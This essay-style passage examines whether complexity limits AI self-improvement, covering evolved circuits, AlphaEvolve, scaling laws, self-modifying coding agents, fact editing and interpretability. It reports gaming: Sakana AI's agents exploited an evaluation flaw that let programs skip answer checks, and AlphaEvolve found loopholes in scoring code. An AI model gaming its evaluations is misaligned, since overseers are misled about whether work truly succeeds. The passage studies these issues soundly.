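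A more serious doubt is how widely the rule applies. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks which problems resemble the ones that search and learning have solved, and what to do where current methods give diminishing returns. Sutton's examples all have clear scores. A program wins or loses a game, and a transcript or image label is right or wrong. His history is much weaker evidence about work that is hard to score, such as choosing which scientific question to study.

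### A circuit that nobody designed

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used trial and error to get a physical circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He built it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire. The task should have been hard, because the circuit had only 100 cells and no clock, and each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

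Thompson started with 50 random designs, each a string of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each design onto the chip, played it ten bursts of tone, scored the output and bred the next generation from the better designs. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible faults. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. Only 32 of the cells mattered, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet holding one of these unconnected cells at a constant value made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that it influenced its neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. Human designers limit how parts can interact so that they can analyse a circuit, but Thompson's procedure did not favour circuits that people could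 analyse.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the experiment, but made mistakes outside it. In a test described in the 1997 paper, Thompson moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, where the best design scored about 7% worse. Another design in the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations removed the remaining faults. Popular accounts often describe a harsher test, in which the circuit failed when moved to another chip.

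He proposed solving this with more testing, scoring each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. No one would have to understand the circuit, but someone would have to know that temperature and voltage matter.

### Score-guided search by AI

Thompson's mutations were random, but AI systems can now propose better changes because they can read what they are changing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the system that simplified Google's chip circuit. Its language models rewrite a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and a database keeps the good ones as starting points for the next round.

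Google DeepMind reported several gains from it:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.
- A calculation used in training Gemini, Google's language model, became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- Another widely used piece of AI code, FlashAttention, ran up to 32.5% faster.
- In a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

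The Gemini result is a small example of recursive self-improvement, since Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes. It also shows a bottleneck. If making the calculation 23% faster saved only 1% of training time, the calculation took up about 5% of the total, so even eliminating it would have saved only about 5%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had taken two days to improve the rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own reports, but others have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

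*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a more direct measure of progress, a test that Anthropic repeats for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

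Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not mean that the company can train its own models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same, and it suggests that the models' ability rose faster than the difficulty of finding further speedups. But the program is small, so the test provides little evidence about whether complexity would slow the same work on a large one.

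These systems are also weaker evidence against premise 3 than gradient descent is, because a language model may understand much of the code it edits. People can easily understand some of the results too. Google DeepMind chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule partly because engineers could read and correct it. But the results do show that once people have supplied a good way to score results, they no longer have to work out each improvement themselves.

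### What people still have to understand

Thompson concluded that designing the evaluation could itself be "a non-trivial task." He first tried scoring only whether the output was above or below a fixed voltage, and evolution made no progress. A later version gave some credit to circuits that simply connected the input to the output, and populations got stuck on these useless designs. Thompson had to adjust the formula until these designs scored zero.

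Developers also have to understand their data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, a weakness that tests on X-rays from familiar hospitals had not revealed.

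Training can also become unstable. If the step size in the two-weight example were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the first step would overshoot and raise the error from 4 to 73, and the second would raise it to about 6,300. Choosing a step size is easy with two weights, but large networks can become unstable even after weeks of normal training. When Google trained its PaLM language model in 2022, the error jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. This prevented the jump from recurring, although the same data caused no jump when they used it at a different point in training. The engineers had to notice the problem and know a remedy, but they didn't need to know what had gone wrong inside the weights.

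A gamed score, where a system scores well without doing what people wanted, may be the hardest thing to recognize. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI agents had made programs for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outside engineers soon found that one program reported as very fast was slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check on their answers. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has used AlphaEvolve on many problems, reported that it also tended to find loopholes in the scoring code.

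Careful evaluators can close many of these loopholes. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrites a program that searches for a better bound on the work needed to multiply large matrices. A separate program then recalculates the bound with exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot make it look better than it is. Anyone can run this check without knowing how the search found the bound.

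### Whether the brake moves to evaluation

Even a good evaluator becomes less reliable as real improvements get rarer. Suppose a test passes every real improvement but also passes one in a thousand of the other changes. When one proposed change in a hundred is a real improvement, about 9% of the changes that pass are mistakes. That share rises to about 91% when only one in ten thousand is a real improvement. Developers would then need a much stricter test to keep making progress, even if each proposed change took no more resources than before.

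Something like the complexity brake could return if people struggle to understand what a score measures, rather than how the system works. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what they rewarded before the system reached valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) likewise describes a process that starts with a person writing expert instructions, initial code and an evaluator.

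But months of preparation aren't always necessary. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on mathematical problems in hours, presumably because mathematicians had already defined exactly what counted as a better answer. Some scores also stay easy to measure however complicated the system becomes, so evaluation doesn't bring back the complexity brake. A program doesn't take longer to time when its code is hard to follow, and a chess program's rating comes from its game results.

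Complexity is more likely to slow improvement when a good test result may not carry over to the real task. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in safety research, roughly how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the stronger model could do. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

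Anthropic has also found that engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The cause may simply be the volume of code. It would be a complexity brake only if each change became harder to judge as the codebase grew, and Anthropic doesn't report whether that is happening.

Anthropic now also has a Claude model review proposed changes. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the model would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's own coding sessions succeeded. If the judge tends to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, it will count sessions with those mistakes as successes.

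## Why training returns shrink as a power law

Gradient descent works on very large networks, but each further improvement takes far more computing power than the last. For language models, this relation is regular enough that developers use it to plan training runs. The relation is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. If ten times as much computing removes 11% of a model's error, the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. The first increase might raise a budget from $1,000 to $10,000, and the fifth from $10 million to $100 million. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria also followed a power law.

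Shrinking training returns look like the complexity brake, because each gain takes more resources than the one before. They are an example of it only if the gains get harder because the system has become more complex.

### The first fits for language models

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its error, usually called loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right token, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 6 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.25%, and a loss of 3 means about 5%.

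Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on web pages. When developers used computing power *C* as efficiently as possible, the loss *L* followed a simple scaling law:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million times as much computing. The team fitted similar laws for the number of weights and the amount of training text, each for cases in which the other resources were plentiful:

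| Resource | Exponent | Loss removed by doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Weights | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,100-fold |
| Training text | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500-fold |

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord reads the same figure off a published graph. Lowering the loss from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in computing, which he calls extreme diminishing returns. The graph looks encouraging because its horizontal axis covers many powers of ten, while its vertical axis covers about half a power of ten.

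The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth 40-fold hardly affected the loss, as long as the number of weights stayed the same. Developers could therefore get a predictable improvement without first working out how to arrange a larger network.

### The error no model can remove

In Kaplan's formula, the loss keeps falling toward zero, although the team noted that the actual loss must flatten out before it reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "She opened the door and saw", however much they know about language.

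Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss to the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with a perfect model. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the network trains on more text.

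Hoffmann's team also found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any extra computing to make models larger, partly because of how it adjusted the step size during training. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing model size and text about equally. To test this, it trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

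Training takes computing roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*. With the best split between the two, the removable part of the loss falls as *C*^(−0.154), where the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28). Halving the removable loss then takes about 91 times as much computing rather than a million times as much. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Removable loss | Total loss |
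|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 91 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 8,300 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| 760,000 | 0.03 | 1.72 |

Under the revised formula, a millionfold increase in computing power removes about seven-eighths of the error that better models can remove, but it lowers the total loss by only 11%. Under Kaplan's formula, the same increase would halve the total loss. The difference arises because the revised formula attributes most of Chinchilla's loss to unpredictability in the text, which no model can remove. Chinchilla typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and by this formula a perfect model would reach about 18%.

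The exact numbers are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, gives a floor of about 1.82 and somewhat larger exponents. With those exponents, halving the removable loss takes about 50 times as much computing. The exponents also vary between experiments, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such a law as "a local empirical model". A fit to past models is fair evidence about the next model but much weaker evidence about models a million times larger.

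### An explanation from geometry

Suppose someone wants to estimate temperatures between thermometers. Halving the distance between thermometers takes twice as many along a road, four times as many across a field, and eight times as many throughout a volume of air. In *d* dimensions, it takes 2^*d* times as many.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that neural networks face the same problem. Their data can vary in some number of independent ways, called the intrinsic dimension. A network divides the possibilities into small regions and, if its units replace negative totals with zero, fits a flat surface to each region. Halving a region's width cuts the gap between the flat surface and the true curve to a quarter, and the squared error to a sixteenth. If *s* is the width of a region, the loss shrinks as *s*^4 while the number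 of weights grows as *s*^(−*d*). Together these give:

*L* ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*)

Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for weights corresponds to about 53 dimensions. Halving the loss requires the network's regions to be only 16% narrower, but narrowing them in all 53 dimensions takes about 9,000 times as many weights.

The theory predicted the exponents well when small networks learned to copy other networks whose inputs Sharma and Kaplan controlled. It did less well with language models, whose intrinsic dimension they measured as at least 90. They had expected the formula to give only a lower bound on the exponent, because data with a simple hidden structure are easier to learn. The result therefore doesn't contradict them, but the theory still didn't predict how quickly language models improve.

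Later work also links the exponents to dimension, but not always by the same formula. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the exponents for both data and network size to dimension. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) presents a theory of transformers, the type of network that most language models use, and gives an exponent of 2/*d* for network size.

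### An explanation from rare skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start instead from the idea that a model learns many separate skills, such as completing a common phrase or adding two numbers. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the *k*th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(*α* + 1), the loss that remains after *n* skills comes from all the rarer ones:

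remaining loss ∝ 1/(*n* + 1)^(*α* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2)^(*α* + 1) + … ≈ 1/(*αn*^*α*)

This is a power law in the number of skills. If each skill takes the same number of weights, it is also a power law in the size of the network. More text helps more slowly because a rare skill appears in few examples, and it may take a great deal of text to include enough of them.

The theory's predictions held in a small experiment. Networks were trained on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

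Real language models match this theory less closely. The first six models in the Pythia series fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest did not fit well. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than all at once, so if there are separate skills, most tokens depend on more than one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this theory with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The domino model agrees better with published results on how the effects of size and training time compare, but neither explains all the exponents.

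In both the geometric and the rare-skills explanations, returns shrink for reasons other than the network becoming harder to understand. In Michaud's theory, the thousandth skill takes no more weights than the first, and it reduces the loss less only because fewer predictions require it. A skill that matters in one sentence in a million could still be very valuable to whoever wrote that sentence.

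### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have put much more computing power into two other methods. One is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The other is having a finished model reason at length before it answers, which increases inference, the computing the model uses for each answer.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns to inference and reinforcement learning using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Two later comparisons are consistent with this. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much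 reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its performance with about a third as many tokens, and GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar amount.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. If it adds 1% to the cost of a model's main training, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once it costs as much as the main training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached about that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were not far behind.

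Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to this analysis. It accepts that more inference is often the better purchase but treats the 10,000-fold figure cautiously, because that figure comes from the slopes of a few points on charts that lack numbers on one axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, though the study used much less computing than OpenAI had.

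A related dispute is over what long tasks cost. METR measures the tasks AI agents can complete by how long they take people. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used one of METR's charts to work out what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of around 45 minutes but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, roughly what a human engineer costs. Models on the chart that managed longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence, since the chart covered few models and may have overstated OpenAI's prices.

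Epoch AI replies that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, and the total cost was roughly a third as much.

Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord is describing the newest abilities and Epoch AI older ones. An ability that costs ten times too much when it first appears would become affordable in 12 to 17 months at Epoch AI's rates. This would delay the use of new abilities without stopping progress. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so progress in 2026 does not test his forecast.

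### How the yardstick changes the answer

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Whether progress slowed during that time depends on how people measure it.

| Yardstick | Change in a year | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Removable loss, from fivefold computing in Hoffmann's formula | Falls 22% | Each year's reduction is smaller |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises about 14 points | Each year's gain is the same |
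| Length of task that models complete | Grows about eightfold | Each year's gain is much larger |

Epoch AI gives the 14-point figure for the period since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. An earlier estimate put the overall rise since 2024 at about 15 points. The growth in task length assumes a doubling about every four months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using METR's data on tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

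Each 14-point gain on the index took about five times as much training compute as the one before. The same fivefold increases in compute brought eightfold increases in task length. Progress therefore appears to face a severe brake when measured by the index, but none when measured by task length.

The last two rows may describe the same progress on different scales. Epoch AI sets the index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Globaia, a website that charts the scores, explains that only the distance between models is meaningful. One point need not equal a fixed amount of useful work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths, which turns the exponential rise into a roughly straight line. At these rates, about 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of task length. Felten's chess ratings had the same ambiguity.

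Small reductions in error can also make long tasks possible. If one mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 1% of its steps wrong has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. A model that gets 0.5% wrong has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete at the same odds, even though accuracy per step rises by only half a percentage point in this example.

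But the fall in loss from more computing cannot explain the whole trend in task length. If computing grows fivefold a year, Hoffmann's removable loss halves about every 2.8 years. If mistakes fell at the same rate, task length would double every 2.8 years rather than every four months. The rest of the growth must come from other sources, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better algorithms and models that notice and correct their own mistakes.

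Task length also has weaknesses as a measure. The tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests.

### What better algorithms contribute

Developers can reach the same loss with less computing power if they train more efficiently. According to Hoffmann's formula, for example, splitting computing between model size and training text the way Chinchilla did would have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the computing Gopher used. Finding that split took careful training experiments, but it didn't require knowing what Gopher's weights were doing.

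Researchers often describe such savings as extra effective computing power. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* cites estimates that better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3 a year and cheaper hardware a factor of about 1.4. If the computing power used for training also grows fivefold a year, the algorithmic gains bring the growth in effective computing power to about 15-fold a year.

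If spending stopped growing, better algorithms and cheaper hardware would still increase effective computing about 4.2-fold a year. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective computing, these figures roughly imply that its annual gain would fall from 14 points to about 7.

The estimate is probably too optimistic. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress might slow too. The estimate also includes gains that came partly from longer reasoning, not just from training. The factor of 3 is uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold.

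Most algorithmic gains seem to lower the whole curve rather than make it steeper. Sharma and Kaplan note that an older type of language model improved with size at about the same rate as the type that replaced it, but from a higher loss. In their theory, the rates match because both types learned from the same data, and the data's dimension sets the slope. A steeper curve would help more than a lower one because its advantage would grow as models got larger. The newer reinforcement learning method that Epoch AI cites may be an example of a steeper curve, if its advantage lasts at larger scales.

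### A limit on resources

Allen and Greaves thought progress would slow because people would have more to understand. The power law describes a different limit, where training still works but each gain takes more chips, text and electricity. A developer with enough money can buy these without understanding the model's weights any better.

The limit is still serious. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year while the computing a dollar buys grows only 1.4-fold, the cost of the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would go from $100 million to about $58 billion in five years. Developers would have to slow the growth in computing or find cheaper ways to get the same results long before the power law stopped holding.

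Greater understanding could relieve this shortage by helping researchers find those more efficient methods. But the complexity brake could return if training methods became so complicated that each further threefold saving in computing took more researchers than the last. Comprehension would then be limiting progress, even though computing would appear to be the limit. Scaling laws can't show this, because they measure the resources used in a training run and not the work of designing it.

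## Whether an AI must understand its own weights to improve itself

A developer can pay for a larger training run without knowing what any single weight does. An AI system improving itself might be able to do the same, or it might first have to understand its own weights, depending on what it changes.

| What the system does | What changes | What it has to know about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a successor | A new model's weights | Nothing about individual weights, but it needs good data, training code and tests |
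| Fine-tunes itself, meaning that it trains further on a small set of examples | Its own weights, through gradient descent | Nothing about individual weights, but it needs examples that teach the right thing |
| Edits its own weights directly | Weights that it selects | Roughly where the relevant information is, and what else depends on it |
| Rewrites the software around the model | Tools, instructions and working methods | Nothing, but it needs to know how the model behaves |

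An AI that trains a successor uses gradient descent, as human developers do, so it doesn't need to understand the weights any better than they do. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by rewriting code, without examining what Gemini's weights computed. Researchers have tested the other three approaches more directly.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. This is the strictest form of premise 3. It is impractical because nobody can prove, for example, that giving an AI system another tool will make it a better programmer.

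Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, an AI model connected to tools so that it can read, edit and run software. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round had three steps:

1. A fixed program chose an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
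2. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempted a set of programming tasks, and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score had risen from 14% to 38%, so selecting the best agents on a small test exaggerated the gain.

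Many of the changes were simple, such as viewing selected lines instead of a whole file, or attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. When the original agent made every modification, the gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that better agents were also better at modifying agents. The archive also mattered, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

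Zhang, Hu and colleagues then ran other models with the improved software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 59.5% with the improved software and 19% with the original. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rates were 33% and 23%. Software that helps models with such different weights can't depend on detailed knowledge of any one set of weights.

However, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the unchanged model limited what any agent could do. The agents also could not change the program that chose among them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit their own procedures for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two systems that came after the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole lineages of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent changes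 its own tools while it works on a task.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any runnable procedure by which a system tries to improve its future self. The procedure could change the weights, the way the model produces answers or the surrounding software. SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), uses a narrower kind of self-edit, in which the model writes training examples or chooses training settings and gradient descent then updates the weights.

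In the main experiment, a model with about 7 billion weights read a short passage and wrote statements that followed from it. A program fine-tuned the model on those statements, then asked it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. To teach the model to write more useful statements, the team had it write five sets for each of 50 passages, tested every set, and trained it to imitate the most successful ones. The results after two rounds of this were:

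| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lead over statements written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, is negligible for single passages but larger for 200 passages together. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose training settings for abstract visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing. But the test used only eight puzzles, all selected because a model of this kind could solve them with the right settings, and the model solved all eight with settings designed by people.

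The model's input never included its own weights, which would have been too large to fit. It learned which sentences led to correct answers after it was trained on them, just as a student can learn that flashcards work without knowing any neuroscience.

Because the model did not understand its own weights, it gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages as it updated itself on new ones. Each update changes weights that earlier knowledge may depend on, and nothing in the procedure identifies which ones to leave alone. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing updates that damage earlier results, which would require more testing but no greater understanding of the weights. Each trial already takes 30 to 45 seconds and needs questions with known answers. Further rounds of practice also brought smaller gains.

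### Editing a stored fact

Understanding matters most when someone changes particular weights by hand. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. To find where a model stored the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they scrambled its internal values for the name "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original values one place at a time. Restoring the values in certain middle layers, at the last word of the name, often brought the answer back.

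"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" treated a middle layer of a language model as a lookup table in which a name retrieves facts, and calculated a small change to the layer's weights that would make the name retrieve a different fact. An edited model could answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even when the question was reworded. A year later, the same team changed thousands of facts at once.

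Changing one fact can require changing others, though. If someone has a different father, for example, the person may also have different siblings. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing one fact in a model often left related facts unchanged, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that repeated edits made models forget gradually at first and then fail abruptly.

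Even the theory behind the method is doubtful. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that locating a fact by Meng's procedure barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. Partial understanding therefore let researchers change one answer without being able to predict what else would change.

Weights can also be changed directly without understanding what they do. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a system called GENOME that evolves small sets of weights added to a model. Companies make models more capable mainly by training them, so the difficulty of editing weights by hand does little to slow the companies down.

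### Whether a mind can understand itself

The physicist Emerson Pugh is usually credited with the quip that if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. In 1952, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued more carefully that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects, so no brain could fully explain its own workings.

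One version of this worry is that a mind has no room for a complete description of itself, because the description would seem to need its own description, and so on forever. John von Neumann found a way around this in the late 1940s when he designed a machine that could reproduce itself. One part builds whatever a blueprint describes, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, so the blueprint has to describe only the machine, not itself. Programmers use the same method to write programs that print their own complete code. A program can also simulate itself for a limited number of steps.

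A system can be completely described and still not be understood, as Rule 30 shows. A program that simulates itself step by step gets the result no sooner than it would by running. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program improves it, so even a system with perfect access to its own code would have to rely on tests for many changes.

An AI needs much less than a complete understanding of its weights to improve itself. Researchers can change one fact a model has learned while understanding only part of the network. Developers can also choose a better model size with Hoffmann's scaling law, which describes a network by little more than its number of weights and its amount of training text.

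A mind can also use knowledge stored outside it. At one token per weight, a model with 100 billion weights would fill a million-token context window 100,000 times. But the weights are also a file on a computer, and an AI with suitable tools and permission could examine them a piece at a time and keep notes. Similarly, no chip engineer remembers where all 80 billion transistors are on Nvidia's H100. But any simplified account may omit something that a change then damages.

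### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that an AI can keep improving itself without people only if it can simulate its own operation and use the results to choose changes. They call this ability introspection. They draw an analogy to von Neumann's idea that a machine must be above a critical size to make machines at least as complex as itself.

It has been proved that if an idealized program, finite and self-contained, can direct changes to every part of itself, it must contain a description from which it can reconstruct itself and something that can interpret that description. No one has established that a deployed language model can read and control all its weights, so the proof has not been shown to apply to today's models.

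They also point out that models that revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning, and sometimes they make it worse. Evidence about models' knowledge of themselves is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. In another, models inferred their own settings no better than they inferred another model's.

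The proof has limited relevance to AI companies because their development process is not self-contained. The weights are stored on disks, a separate program does the training, and people supply tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL improved using outside tests, without reading any weights. A simpler explanation for the plateaus could be that a model has little to learn from when it revises its work without new information. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present no new data and acknowledge that there is no single scale for measuring the threshold, so the conjecture will be hard to test.

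### How much of a network people can explain

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network's weights compute. They can't just label each unit, because a unit often responds to several unrelated features of the input. This happens partly because a network can represent more features than it has units.

Suppose a network has two units and must represent three features. It can give each feature a direction on a flat surface, 120 degrees from the other two. When only feature A is present, the reading along A's direction is 1 and the readings along B's and C's are −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only A's reading. If A and B are both present, their readings are each only 0.5. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together only about 3 times in 10,000. The network therefore loses little accuracy by overlapping its features,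 but anyone who inspects one unit sees a mixture of them.

Researchers can partly separate such mixtures. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that replaces parts of a model with a more readable network and follows how features affect one another on a single prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". The team said the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

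The same work showed why asking a model how it works is unreliable. When adding two-digit numbers, Claude estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

A newer method detects concepts that a model is using but has not written down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes in a network's internal values affect the chance of each word appearing now or later, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a pattern for each word. They call the space formed by combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space.

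The patterns affect what the model does as well as what it says. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appears before the answer, 8, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer to 6. When the researchers removed the most active patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero.

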